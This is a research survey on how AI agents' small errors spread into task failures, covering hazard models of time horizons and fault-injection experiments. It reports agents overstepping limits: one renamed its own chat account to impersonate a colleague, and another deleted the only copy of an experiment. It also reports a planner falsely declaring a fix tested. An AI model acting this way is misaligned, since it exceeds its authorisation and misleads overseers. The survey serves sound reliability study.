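# Do small errors by AI agents grow into large failures? Evidence on spread, detection and recovery

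## How an agent works and what counts as a small flaw

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a goal by repeatedly choosing an action, running it through a tool and reading the result. People now give agents jobs that take dozens or hundreds of these cycles, such as repairing a software repository or analysing a biological dataset. Each cycle builds on the results of earlier ones, so a misread page or a wrong tool call near the start can affect everything after it. Someone who looks only at the final answer may never notice the mistake.

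Researchers can measure how often an agent's small errors grow into large failures, how this happens, and how much of it people can stop. Engineers study a similar question about cracks in metal parts, and they call the crack length at which a part breaks under a given load its critical flaw size. Applying this idea to agents requires care in defining what a flaw is and what makes one small.

### The loop and the harness

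*TheAgentCompany* (Xu, Song and colleagues, 2024) describes the cycle for OpenHands, the open-source agent software used in most of its tests. At each step, the language model receives a prompt containing the history of the run and the latest observation, and writes the next action, which is a terminal command, Python code, or a browser operation such as a click. OpenHands executes the action, collects the result, such as the command's output or a text rendering of a web page, and adds it to the history for the next step.

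A step is one cycle of reasoning, action and observed result, and a run is the whole sequence of steps on one task (research papers often say "trajectory"). Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) gathered 2,518 runs of coding, computer-use and science agents for *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*. The computer-use tasks took 33 steps on average, and the longest runs reached 200.

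The model only produces text. The software around it, called the harness, builds the model's context, runs its tools and stores its state. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of research on long tasks, lists the harness's parts as a control loop, a sandbox where tools execute, a layer that reads and writes memory, logic for retries and recovery, and any coordination of further agents. Errors can also begin in the harness. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) reports runs in which the harness printed a final answer that no agent had produced, after the model provider's content filter had cut the run short.

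The model carries nothing from one step to the next except its trained weights. At step 40, it has only those weights and whatever the harness puts into that step's prompt, so a wrong line in the history can reappear at every later step until something corrects or removes it.

### Where state persists

The nearest store is the context, the text that the model can read at a given step. Chen and colleagues distinguish the length of the context from long-term memory, which is whether information from one step or session remains available at a later one. A harness can keep information available throughout a long task, even with a short context, by summarising as it goes. But summaries sometimes change the information they keep. Wang and colleagues give the example of a summary that turns "not checked" into "verified".

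*Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveys systems whose behaviour depends on earlier sessions. It counts as state not only memories but also lists of open tasks, permissions, credentials, records shared by several agents, and commitments to outside parties. Any of these can influence a later action. For example, a stored preference can fill in the default arguments of a tool call, and a summary from months ago can override fresh evidence because it ranks higher in retrieval. The stores also differ in what it takes to correct a wrong item.

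| Where the state sits | A wrong item there | What it takes to put it right |
|---|---|---|
| Context | A misread result in the run's history | A correction, or a return to an earlier point in the run |
| Long-term memory | An outdated preference that later sessions retrieve | Deleting the item and whatever the system derived from it |
| Files and databases | A deleted directory, an altered record | A backup, if anyone kept one |
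| Messages to other agents | A guess that the recipient takes for a fact | Correcting every agent that relied on it |
| Outside services | A payment, a message to a customer | A new action that offsets the effect, where one exists |

Conventional integrity checks offer limited protection. Wang and colleagues point out that such a check can confirm only that nobody has altered or damaged a stored item. An intact note may still be false, and finding that out requires checking what it claims and which source it relies on. They describe a run of HyperAgent, a system in which a planner hands work to other agents, on a bug in the plotting library Matplotlib. The testing agent ran a script that needed a person to operate a window, and got back only a message about a font cache. Its report to the planner said that the fix worked, but ended by calling the output "just an example". The planner received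 the full report, including this caveat, but thanked the agent for the results, declared the solution tested and closed the task.

### Errors, failures and what lies between

In *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (2004), Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues define three linked terms. A fault is the cause of an error. An error is the part of a system's state that may lead to a failure, and a failure is the event in which the delivered service departs from correct service. They stress that many errors never cause a failure. Redundancy, intended or not, may stop an error. The system may also never use the incorrect part of its state, or may overwrite it first.

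Researchers who study agents use "error" and "failure" a little differently. *Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) reserves "error" for a problematic step and "failure" for the final outcome. This report uses similar definitions. An error is a step, belief or stored item that is wrong on the evidence available at the time, and a failure is the run's violation of its task or of a safety requirement.

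Wang and colleagues define a task as *S* = (*G*, *I*, *A*, *B*), where *G* is the condition that the final state must satisfy, *I* is the set of conditions that must hold where they apply, *A* is the set of authorised actions and *B* is the budget. The agent completes the task if *G* is true at the end. It completes the task within policy only if *G* is true, every action it took belongs to *A*, and the conditions in *I* held. So a malformed tool call that the agent repairs is an error but not a failure, while an unauthorised disclosure is a failure regardless of the final answer.

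For labelling individual steps, Rahman and colleagues use a stricter rule. A step is an error if it commits the agent to a decision (merely reading the environment does not count), if it is wrong on what the agent knew then, and if it leads the task away from any path that could still solve it. The last condition sounds final, but a later step may offset the damage, and a run that goes on to solve its task after an error counts as a recovery. Four more terms follow from this kind of labelling:

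- The **first mistake** is the earliest wrong step in a run.
- An **inherited error** is one that an earlier error caused, as opposed to a fresh one.
- A **silent failure** is a failed run whose last step looks correct, so that nothing at the end gives the problem away.
- The **decisive error**, in the work of Zhao and colleagues, is the error that determined the failure. Annotators pick it out in hindsight, and it need not be the first mistake, since the agent may have repaired that one.

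### Two senses of "flaw" and two of "small"

"Flaw" can mean a standing weakness of the model, or of the model and harness together, that can recur in every run. Avižienis and colleagues would call this a dormant fault, which has no effect until some input activates it. For example, the company's document software in Xu and colleagues' study showed users a welcome pop-up, and the OpenHands agent, which read web pages as text, got stuck on many tasks because it failed to click the "x".

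A flaw can also be a wrong item left in one run's state, such as a false belief in the context or a bad record in a database. In the older vocabulary, this is a latent error until someone detects it. Deleting the wrong item doesn't remove the underlying weakness, which can produce another, and retraining the model doesn't repair a file that an earlier run damaged. The comparison with cracks fits the wrong item better, because a crack is also in one specimen and may grow with use. The standing weakness is more like a poor alloy, which makes cracks more likely in every part cast from it.

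"Small" is also ambiguous. An error may be small at the time, because the step departs only slightly from a correct one, or small in its eventual consequence. Rahman and colleagues describe a run in which an error that seemed small at the time had a large consequence. An agent building a software project hit the message "No space left on device" and cleared the largest directory it could find, which held the only copy of a long-running experiment. Weeks of computation were lost, though each step had seemed reasonable and the benchmark scored the task as solved. If nothing the agent could see marked the directory as valuable, a strict reading of the labelling rule might not even count the deletion as an error, despite the size of the loss.

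A large error can also have small consequences. In ordinary programming, a completely wrong command often produces an immediate error message and is corrected with no lasting effect. To study whether errors grow, we should therefore define "small" by an error's size when it is made. If we defined it by consequences, small errors could never lead to large failures. Size at the time is hard to judge, though, because a wrong belief has no obvious equivalent to the length of a crack, which an inspector can measure before the part breaks.

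### A worked example: the renamed account

One run from the simulated company illustrates most of these terms. The task was to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, for the location of a code repository over the company chat, then clone (copy) the repository and start a server. Xu and colleagues briefly describe what the agent did as a fake shortcut. The model was Amazon Nova Pro, an older-generation model, so the run helps explain how this behaviour happens but doesn't show how often current agents do it. Wang and colleagues reconstructed the order of events from the released log, which contains 201 events.

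The agent had an administrator's login to the chat. Its second browser action opened the user administration page. Opening a page changes nothing, so there was no error yet. Seven actions later the agent had changed the name and username of its own account to "Alex Turner". The first mistake is the decision behind that change, to alter the staff directory instead of searching it. (The original summary has the agent renaming another user. The log shows that the account was its own.)

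The wrong item was now in the chat server, outside the agent, where the directory listed two users called Alex Turner. The agent guessed a web address for the repository and another for the company wiki, then ran two web searches, but none of these worked. It then opened a direct message to a different colleague, Mike Chen, and wrote "Hi Alex", asking for the address. Its context now held a second wrong item, the belief that Alex Turner had received the question, so it answered every prompt to continue by saying that it was waiting for him. It gave that answer 81 times before the run stopped after 22 minutes with nothing cloned.

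Two pieces of evidence on the agent's screen had contradicted what it was doing: the duplicate name in the directory and the actual recipient's name in the message header. The agent used neither, and no other part of the system checked them. A single waiting message also looks harmless, so the problem is visible only when such messages repeat.

If an operator had noticed the renaming and restored the agent's memory to the moment before it, the account would still have read "Alex Turner" and Mike Chen would still have had the message. The agent would have begun its second attempt in a company with two Alex Turners and with no memory of the episode. Undoing the change takes a new action in the chat system itself.

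In the notation above, the run failed in two ways. *G* was false at the end because there was no cloned repository and no server, and the renaming was outside *A* because the task gave no authority to edit the directory. Even if a reply had come and the server had started, the renaming would still have been a violation. The run was long, at 98 actions, but only the renaming and the misdirected message changed anything outside the agent. Wang and colleagues suggest a control for each stage: a rule against directory edits in a task that only needs to look someone up, a check of the recipient before sending, and a limit on identical waiting turns, after which the run goes to a person. They based these controls on reading the log and did not test them by rerunning the agent.

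The renaming came before the misdirected message, but we can't tell from the log whether it caused the message. The agent might have written to Mike Chen anyway, in which case the message was a fresh error, unrelated to the renaming. Fresh errors are generally hard to tell from inherited ones. When Rahman and colleagues had two language models sort errors into these categories, the models' agreement was 0.64 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

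### What each kind of evidence can show

Resolving that kind of doubt requires an experiment. Researchers plant an error in some runs, leave others clean and compare what follows. Because they choose which runs receive the error, they can conclude that it caused any difference. However, planted errors may not resemble the ones agents make on their own. Mathematical models are less realistic still. They show what follows from a set of assumptions, such as every step having the same independent chance of going wrong, so their results are only as reliable as those assumptions.

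Recorded runs can show how often an error ends in failure if the collection includes successful runs as well as failed ones. Zhao and colleagues used 610 successful runs and 1,184 failed ones. The 95 runs that Wang and colleagues analysed had all failed, so they can show where errors occur in a failed run but not how often an error ends in failure. Even when a collection includes both kinds of run, a correlation between errors and failures does not prove that the errors caused the failures, because a hard task can produce more of both.

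Incidents in deployment show how severe failures can be when the files, accounts and customers are real. Reports of these incidents seldom include the number of runs that went well. Evidence about what helps has to come from trials that run the same tasks with and without a remedy, such as a check during the run, a saved copy to return to, or a person who must approve the next action.

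## Mathematical models of how errors add up

The simplest mathematical model of a long task is a chain of steps in which any wrong step makes the whole task fail. If an agent gets each step right independently with probability *p*, it completes *N* steps with probability *p*ᴺ. An agent with 99% accuracy per step completes 10 steps about 90% of the time, but 100 steps only about 37%.

### Independent steps

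Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn this formula around to ask how long a task an agent can complete at a chosen success rate *s*. The answer is

*H* = ln(*s*) / ln(*p*)

For *p* = 0.99 and *s* = 0.5, the task length is −0.693 divided by −0.01005, or about 69 steps. For *p* = 0.999, it is about 693 steps. If the agents must succeed 99% of the time, the length falls to one step for the first agent and ten for the second.

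When errors are rare, ln(*p*) is very close to minus the error rate, so halving the error rate roughly doubles the 50% length. Raising accuracy from 99% to 99.5% increases the 50% length from 69 steps to 138, and a further quarter of a percentage point increases it to 277. On a test of short questions, these gains would look like diminishing returns. Sinha and colleagues use this to explain how the length of tasks agents can complete could keep doubling while accuracy per step rises by less and less.

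The formula assumes that accuracy is constant and independent from step to step, and that the agent never corrects itself, so any error fails the task. Sinha and colleagues make these assumptions only for illustration, and in their own experiments accuracy fell after errors. *p*ᴺ overestimates the chance of success if accuracy falls during a run, and underestimates it if agents repair some of their errors.

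Even when the average accuracy is right, it also matters whether errors are independent, because the same number of errors spoils fewer runs when they are concentrated in a few of them. Suppose an agent makes no errors in half its runs and has 98% accuracy per step in the other half, perhaps because it misread the instructions. Its average accuracy at the outset is 99%, but it gets through 100 steps without error 57% of the time, compared with 37% if errors were spread evenly across runs.

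### A half-life measured in human time

Steps also vary in size. One might open a file and the next rewrite a whole module, so a single value of *p* for both is hard to interpret. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, measures a task by the time a skilled person needs for it, rather than by its number of steps. The data came from METR, a research non-profit that tests AI systems. METR gives agents mostly software tasks, times people on the same tasks, and estimates each agent's 50% time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time.

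Ord proposed that each agent has a constant hazard rate. That is, its chance of failing in the next minute of human work, given no failure so far, is the same throughout the task. Success then falls off in the way that a radioactive sample decays, and the 50% time horizon *T* is a half-life. The chance of completing a task of length *t* is

*S*(*t*) = exp[−ln 2 × *t*/*T*]

An agent with a half-life of one hour succeeds on 25% of two-hour tasks and 6% of four-hour tasks, because doubling the length of a task squares the probability of success. The same agent reaches 80% success on tasks of 19 minutes, 90% on tasks of 9 minutes, and 99% on tasks of 52 seconds, about 1/69 of its half-life.

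The best agent in METR's data at the time, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes. From that, the formula predicts an 80% horizon of 19 minutes, and METR measured 15. Ord considered the prediction close enough, given the noise in the measurements. Ord also drew exponential curves over METR's results for six agents and judged by eye that they fitted about as well as METR's own curves, with one adjustable number per agent instead of two. Ord called for a formal statistical test of this comparison.

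People's success rates fell more slowly on long tasks than a constant hazard would predict. They succeeded on about half of the 1.5-hour tasks. A constant hazard would then imply about 6% success at 12 hours, but the actual rate was above 20%. Ord suggested that people may be better at correcting earlier mistakes. The result could also come from pooling people of different ability, because success on the longest tasks would then mostly reflect the strongest of them.

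Ord tentatively explained the agents' apparently constant hazard rate by suggesting that long tasks consist of many subtasks, that failing any one of them fails the whole task, and that current agents are not very good at recovering.

### A hazard that declines

In January 2026, Gus Hamilton re-analysed METR's data with the Weibull curve, a standard tool in survival analysis that lets the hazard change over time. It adds one number, the shape *k*:

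*S*(*t*) = exp[−ln 2 × (*t*/*T*)ᵏ]

With *k* = 1 this is Ord's formula. The hazard rises when *k* is above 1, as it does for a machine part that wears out, and falls when *k* is below 1, so that most failures come early. Hamilton's estimates of *k* were below 1 for every AI model tested and for people. They clustered between 0.6 and 0.9 for leading models and were about 0.37 for people. The table compares a constant hazard (*k* = 1) with a falling one (*k* = 0.6, chosen here for illustration) for an agent whose 50% horizon is one hour.

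| Human time for the task | Success, constant hazard | Success, Weibull with *k* = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 6 minutes | 93% | 84% |
| 30 minutes | 71% | 63% |
| 1 hour | 50% | 50% |
| 2 hours | 25% | 35% |
| 4 hours | 6% | 20% |
| 8 hours | 0.4% | 9% |

A declining hazard improves the odds of success on long tasks but shortens the tasks an agent can complete with high reliability. The task length at which this agent succeeds 99% of the time drops from 52 seconds to about 3 seconds.

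In a February 2026 update, Ord accepted that agents' hazard is probably not constant but declines as the task goes on. Ord was persuaded because the estimated shape parameter was below 1, which means a declining hazard, for every model. A better fit alone would not have been enough, since a curve with an extra adjustable parameter always fits at least as well.

There is a third candidate, the curve that METR itself uses. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, write it as

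ln[*p*/(1 − *p*)] = *α* − *β* log₂(*t*)

where *p* is now the chance of success on the whole task, and *α* and *β* are fitted to each agent. When Hamilton compared this with the Weibull curve, each fitted better for seven language models, and a pooled analysis slightly favoured METR's. The two nearly coincide for success rates between 20% and 80%, where most of the information lies, and part company at the ends. In replying to Hamilton, Ord noted that the Weibull curve puts the 99% horizon at about a twentieth of the length given by METR's curve, and that the data do not show which to believe.

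More data of the same kind would not help much. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that measuring a 99% horizon would take many more tasks, and very short ones, and that a few broken tasks could distort the result. Hamilton estimated that telling the two curves apart at failure rates near 0.01% would take more than 10,000 tasks, and METR has 228. Estimates of how long an agent can work at 99% reliability therefore depend largely on the choice of curve.

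### How long the horizons are now

Horizons have grown much longer since Ord wrote. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that by March 2026, METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. An early version of Claude Mythos Preview then reached at least 16 hours, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. In May, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks.

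METR published its next measurements on 20 November 2026 in a post, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports, citing the news site The Information, that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this task length is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

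If an agent has a 50% horizon of one 40-hour working week, a constant hazard implies 99% success on tasks of about 35 minutes. A Weibull curve with a shape of 0.6 implies 99% success only on tasks of about two minutes. The choice of curve therefore makes a large difference to how much work someone would decide to hand over between checks.

Errors in the human times also affect the horizons. Nguyen and Fithian note that METR had no valid human measurements for 29% of the 228 tasks and used an expert's estimate instead. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that uncertainty in the human times affects the horizons more than their doubling times. A systematic error as large as the spread between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, while doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation tested.

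### Easy and hard tasks in one average

METR's data cannot show whether an agent becomes more dependable the longer it works. A declining hazard seems to suggest that it does, which would be odd if errors lead to further errors. Each row of the dataset that Nguyen and Fithian used records which agent attempted which task, how long the task takes a person, and whether the run succeeded, but not when a failed run went wrong. "Hazard" here therefore describes how success differs between shorter and longer tasks, and longer tasks are not simply shorter ones that continue.

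A mixture of easy and hard tasks can produce the decline by itself. Most runs on hard tasks fail early, so the runs that remain are increasingly those on easy tasks. Ord raised this possibility in 2025, noting that tasks may differ in difficulty per minute and that averaging several exponential curves gives a curve with a falling hazard.

The failure rate across all runs can fall over time even if the risk rises within every run. Suppose an agent starts 100 easy tasks and 100 hard ones. In the first hour, it fails 10% of the easy tasks and 80% of the hard ones. In the second hour, errors have built up, and it fails 20% of the remaining easy tasks and 90% of the remaining hard ones. The overall failure rate still falls from 45% to about 33%, because most of the hard tasks failed in the first hour.

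- In the first hour, 10 easy and 80 hard tasks fail, which is 90 out of 200, or 45%.
- In the second hour, 18 of the 90 remaining easy tasks and 18 of the 20 remaining hard tasks fail, which is 36 out of 110, or 33%.

The risk has risen by ten percentage points for both kinds of task, yet the average risk has fallen from 45% to 33%. An analyst who saw only the totals would find that 55% of the tasks survived one hour and 37% survived two. With a constant hazard, only 30% would have survived two hours, so the analyst would conclude that the hazard was declining.

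METR's results give strong evidence of such a mixture. The agent built on GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR normally runs each task six times. If the agent had had a 50% chance of success on every task, all six runs would have had the same result on only about 3% of the tasks, not two-thirds of them. The uncertainty in a 50% success rate therefore came mostly from which task the agent was given, rather than from chance errors during a run.

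Nguyen and Fithian build this variation into their statistics. In their main model, each task has a hidden difficulty made up of a part that depends on how long the task takes a human, a part shared with similar tasks, and a part unique to the task. The model also allows an agent's repeated runs on the same task to be more alike than difficulty alone would explain. When they fitted it to data on 228 tasks and 26 AI models, the part that depends on human time was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and rose fairly steadily elsewhere. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

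This result is hard to reconcile with any theory in which risk accumulates by the minute. If the risk of failure per minute were constant, a 30-minute task would carry fifteen times the accumulated risk of a 2-minute one, but for these agents it was scarcely harder. The time a task takes a human seems to be a rough proxy for its difficulty and a poor measure of how many chances an agent has to go wrong. Researchers have to examine the steps within a run to find out whether errors grow during it.

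### Clean, contaminated and failed

A slightly more detailed model uses three states to separate making an error from failing because of it, which none of the curves so far does. A run is clean when it has no uncorrected error, contaminated when it has one but could still succeed, and failed when it has violated its task's requirements. The model is a Markov chain, meaning that at each step the run stays in its current state or moves to another with probabilities that depend only on the current state.

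Suppose that at each step a clean run has a 3% chance of picking up an error, and a contaminated run has a 5% chance of failing and a chance *r* of recovering. Each row of the matrix gives the probabilities of where a run in one state will be one step later, so each row adds up to 1.

| From | To clean | To contaminated | To failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.97 | 0.03 | 0 |
| Contaminated | *r* | 0.95 − *r* | 0.05 |
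| Failed | 0 | 0 | 1 |

If all runs start clean, applying the matrix 100 times gives the share of runs in each state after 100 steps. A run counts as surviving if it has not failed, even if it still carries an error.

| Recovery per step, *r* | Chance that a contamination ends in failure | Survival at 100 steps | Clean at 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.11 | 0.05 |
| 5% | 1/2 | 0.31 | 0.23 |
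| 10% | 1/3 | 0.44 | 0.36 |
| 25% | 1/6 | 0.64 | 0.58 |
| 50% | 1/11 | 0.77 | 0.73 |

The second column shows the chance that a contaminated run fails before it recovers, which is 0.05/(0.05 + *r*). With no recovery, every contaminated run fails given enough steps. With a 25% chance of recovery per step, five out of six contaminations clear up before the run fails. This raises survival at 100 steps from 0.11 to 0.64, even though the agent makes errors just as often when it is clean.

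To reach the same survival without recovery, the agent would need an error rate a little under 0.6% instead of 3%. The first few percentage points of recovery raise survival the most. Increasing recovery from zero to 5% raises it as much as halving the error rate does, while increasing recovery from 25% to 50% raises survival by only 0.13.

Survival also depends on how quickly contamination leads to failure. If the chance of failure per step after contamination were 25% instead of 5%, a 25% recovery rate would give survival of only 0.24, because half of all contaminations would end in failure. An agent has many chances to catch a wrong belief that sits unused in a summary, but it may have none to catch an error in a command that deletes files.

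The model also weakens Ord's inference that a constant hazard points to poor recovery. A run must become contaminated before it can fail, so the hazard is zero at the first step, then climbs and soon levels off. With 25% recovery, the hazard settles at about 0.46% per step and survival then falls almost exponentially, even though the agent repairs most of its errors. With no recovery, the hazard levels off at about 3%. A constant hazard is therefore compatible with either very good recovery or none, and distinguishing the two requires separate rates of error, recovery and failure.

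The 3%, 5% and 25% rates in the example are illustrative rather than measured, and real values would differ between agents, tasks and harnesses. The zeros in the matrix are also assumptions. In the model, a clean run can't fail in one step, but a real agent can do something unauthorised and irreversible in a single action.

The model makes three other simplifications that matter for whether small errors grow. It assumes that a contaminated run has the same chance of recovery at every step, however long the error has been there. In practice, later work may come to depend on the error, making recovery less likely over time and failure more likely. The model also doesn't distinguish a run with one wrong belief from a run with ten. Finally, it assumes that recovery is complete, though an agent that corrects its own memory may leave behind effects of the error, such as a renamed account or a sent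 message.

Researchers can relax each of these assumptions by adding states or letting the rates change, but they need data to estimate each addition. Estimating the recovery rate requires data that include successful runs. Wang and colleagues found no response that removed the wrong state, but they looked only at failed runs.

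## Experiments that plant an error and watch what follows

A researcher who plants an error knows when it entered the run and can count how often agents recover or fail. In ordinary runs, it can be hard to tell whether an error caused the failures that followed it. Wang and colleagues cite figures for SWE-agent, a coding agent running on GPT-4, whose edits eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time, but only 57.2% of the time after a failed edit. The failed edit may have confused the model, or the file may have been hard to edit, in which case an agent with a clean history would have done just as badly.

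Running the same tasks with and without a planted error separates these explanations, but chance can also produce a difference between the two sets of runs. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, Kraishan (2026) ran the same model on the same task twice with no planted error, and the two runs ended in the same state only 63.3% of the time. A good experiment therefore needs repeated runs without the error for comparison.

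### Errors in the model's own history

Sinha and colleagues tested whether a model's mistakes make further mistakes more likely, using a task that requires no planning or outside knowledge. The model receives a dictionary that assigns a whole number between −99 and 99 to each of a set of common five-letter words. At each turn it gets one word, looks up its number, adds it to a running total and replies with the new total. If the first two words are worth 12 and −5, the correct replies are 12 and 7.

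The main tests used Qwen3 and Gemma3 models from 2025, with 4 to 32 billion parameters, which answered without writing out their reasoning. All but the two smallest were almost perfect on the first turn. But even the best, Qwen3-32B, made at least one mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs.

Accuracy on individual turns also declined as the task went on. Sinha and colleagues scored a turn as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was wrong. The decline therefore means that the models were making new mistakes more often, not just carrying old ones forward. This could be because the conversation was getting longer, or because it contained more of the model's own mistakes.

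To separate the effect of length from the effect of earlier errors, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier replies with their own, in the same format, and chose what share of them were wrong. When every earlier reply was correct, any decline in accuracy between turn 1 and turn 100 had to come from length. They then held the length at 100 turns and raised the share of wrong replies, so any further decline had to come from the errors. Accuracy fell with length alone, and it fell further as the share of wrong replies rose. This is clear evidence of amplification, because the planted errors caused the model to make more errors of its own.

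Larger models were better than smaller ones at handling long histories, but not at handling errors in them. Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B, each with more than 200 billion parameters, were nearly perfect at turn 100 after a correct history, but got worse as the share of errors in the history rose. Sinha and colleagues suggest that this happens because models are trained to predict likely text, and a transcript full of mistakes is likely to continue with more mistakes. Larger models are better at picking up such patterns.

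Reasoning before each answer removed the effect. Qwen3 models in "thinking" mode were about as accurate at turn 100 when every earlier reply was wrong as when every one was right. Their training, which rewards correct answers, may have weakened the tendency to continue a pattern. They also worked out each turn without referring to their earlier replies. Deleting the old history helped models that don't reason this way, but asking them to check their own answers helped only partly.

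In the running-sum task, a model can easily ignore its earlier replies and recompute the total, because the dictionary and all the earlier words are still in the conversation, but an agent that has deleted a file can't recover it by thinking again. The strongest current agents reason before they act, so the experiment gives little basis for expecting them to copy their own mistakes, though they could still act on false information that a mistake left behind. Sinha and colleagues also report the effect in more realistic agent tests, including the household game ALFWorld and the simulated shop WebShop.

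Lee (2026), in *Capable but Unreliable*, looked for a similar effect in realistic tool use by comparing repeated runs instead of planting errors. The data came from Toolathlon, a benchmark in which 22 models attempted 108 tasks three times each, using applications such as calendars, online shops and databases. The best model, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, solved 38.6% of the tasks. In 515 model-task pairs, some runs succeeded and others failed. The model's ability and the task's difficulty can't explain these mixed results, because neither changed between runs of the same pair.

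For each task, Lee listed the tools that appeared in more than half of the successful runs by other families of models. Successful runs overlapped with this list slightly more than failed runs did, by 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1. After a call to a tool outside the list, the next call was 22.7 percentage points more likely to be outside it too, which more than doubled the usual rate. Successful and failed runs looked alike through the first half and differed detectably only by the three-quarter mark.

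Lee interprets this as gradual drift that feeds on itself. The comparison rules out differences between tasks as the explanation, but cause and effect within a run are less clear. An agent may turn to an unusual tool because something has already gone wrong, and a sensible detour may take several calls to the same unusual tool. A gap that appears late would fit gradual drift, but it would also fit an agent trying anything after the run was already beyond recovery. The pattern could be useful in either case, since Lee estimates that restarting the third of runs that had strayed furthest by the three-quarter mark would raise their success rate by 8.8 points.

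### Errors from tools and other agents

Errors can also reach agents through their tools. Kraishan put a layer of software between agents and their tools that corrupted one tool result in each faulted run. Six models worked through 24 tasks, in areas such as travel booking and file management, for 1,920 trials in total. Three of the four fault types produced an error message: the call timed out, the tool no longer existed, or the tool rejected a parameter as if it had been renamed. In the fourth, the call succeeded but returned a plausible but wrong value, such as a number off by 20% to 60% or a list with one item missing.

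A language model judged from the agent's next words whether the agent had treated the result as a problem. In a sample, its judgements matched a person's 86% of the time. Kraishan counted a run as recovered if the files, bookings and other records ended up the same as in a separate run of the same agent model with no planted error.

| Planted fault | Agent treated the result as a problem | Final state matched a clean run |
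|---|---|---|
| None | 26.8% | 63.3% |
| Timeout | 91.6% | 59.6% |
| Missing tool | 91.2% | 39.9% |
| Renamed parameter | 91.2% | 59.2% |
| Plausible wrong value | 58.8% | 60.4% |

Agents flagged explicit errors in 91.3% of trials, but wrong values in only 58.8%. The lower figure somewhat overstates how well they detected wrong values, because they also reported a problem in 26.8% of the clean trials, where the tool had worked properly. It could also understate detection, because an agent that noticed a wrong value without mentioning it counted as having missed it. Kraishan also told one pair of models to check every tool result, but this made no measurable difference to how often they noticed problems.

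Only the missing tool clearly reduced recovery. The other faults lowered it by three or four points, which is within the normal variation between runs. This apparently strong damping occurred under conditions that favoured recovery, since each fault happened once and later calls worked normally. A tool that returned a wrong value had still done its job correctly. An agent that read a wrong bank balance and reported it to the user would count as recovered if the account itself was untouched.

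Reasoning models did no better overall here than their non-reasoning counterparts. They flagged problems 9.3 points less often, changed their next action 10.4 points more often, and recovered about equally often. Reasoning did help in the running-sum experiment, but there the correct numbers were still in the conversation. After a wrong tool result, an agent often has nothing else to rely on unless it calls the tool again. Reasoning may stop a model from copying its own mistakes without helping it detect false evidence. The six models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may detect more errors.

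*When Messages Go Wrong* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested faults in messages between agents, using more than 29,000 trials on 100 tasks with three models, including DeepSeek V4 Flash. In most trials, the researchers dropped, delayed, cut short or altered one message, or replaced it with an old one. Of the 15,882 trials that a fault reached, 80.2% failed.

Among the 8,335 failures with complete records, 20.7% gave no immediate signal that anything was wrong. The share was 76.2% when a message arrived with parts missing, but zero when the final handoff of evidence never arrived. As with tools, agents were much better at noticing when something didn't arrive than when it arrived with the wrong content.

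The effect of a fault also depended on how the agents were connected. In the chain layout, a planner instructs a worker, the worker sends its evidence to a verifier, and the verifier reports to a deciding agent. In the hierarchy, one supervisor gives the worker its task and judges the result. The flat layout is the chain, except that the worker also sends its evidence directly to the deciding agent. Under faults, the flat layout succeeded in 53.0% of runs, compared with 3.3% for the chain and 3.2% for the hierarchy.

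The extra route explains most of this difference. The table shows DeepSeek V4 Flash's success on website administration tasks when one message was lost.

| Layout | Request to the worker lost | Tool result lost | Handoff of evidence lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 90.7% | 72.2% | 0% |
| Hierarchy | 94.6% | 62.5% | 0% |
| Flat | 87.0% | 75.9% | 94.4% |

When a tool result was lost, the worker could often get results again. Zhou and colleagues traced 110 such runs in the chain and hierarchy layouts. In 82 of them, the worker obtained another table of results, and 74 of those runs succeeded. All 28 runs without another table failed. When evidence was lost at the handoff, the worker had already stopped using tools, so the evidence could arrive only by the extra route. When the fault came before the routes divided, the flat layout's advantage across all the tasks was less than one percentage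 point.

An error faded when the agents had another way to get the correct information, and otherwise it usually ended in failure. Having another way did little about errors that nobody noticed. In a matched comparison, 17.6% of runs in the chain failed without an immediate signal, compared with 16.6% in the flat layout.

The high failure rates partly reflect strict scoring. On some tasks, Zhou and colleagues required the right evidence as well as the right answer. One run with the correct answer counted as a failure because three pieces of supporting evidence were missing. The same kind of fault also did much more harm in some settings than in others. In the flat layout, altering the content of a message led to failure in 99.6% of shopping runs but only 3.1% of software repair runs.

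### Damage to the model itself

To plant a small flaw in the model itself, Rubey, Coalson and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Hardware Faults Manifest Differently in LLM Agents?*, picked one weight at random in models with 27 to 30 billion parameters and flipped two of the bits that store it. They flipped two because the memory in modern AI chips can correct a single flipped bit. The damage lasted for the whole run, so it was a persistent flaw in the model rather than an error in the run's state. They compared more than 4,300 damaged runs with more than 2,400 clean ones.

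Most of the planted faults had little effect. On HomeBench, a test of smart-home commands, Qwen3.6-27B's accuracy fell from 75.6% to 71.4%. Self-correction doesn't explain why the drop was so small, because each task takes a single turn and the agent had no chance to fix its mistakes.

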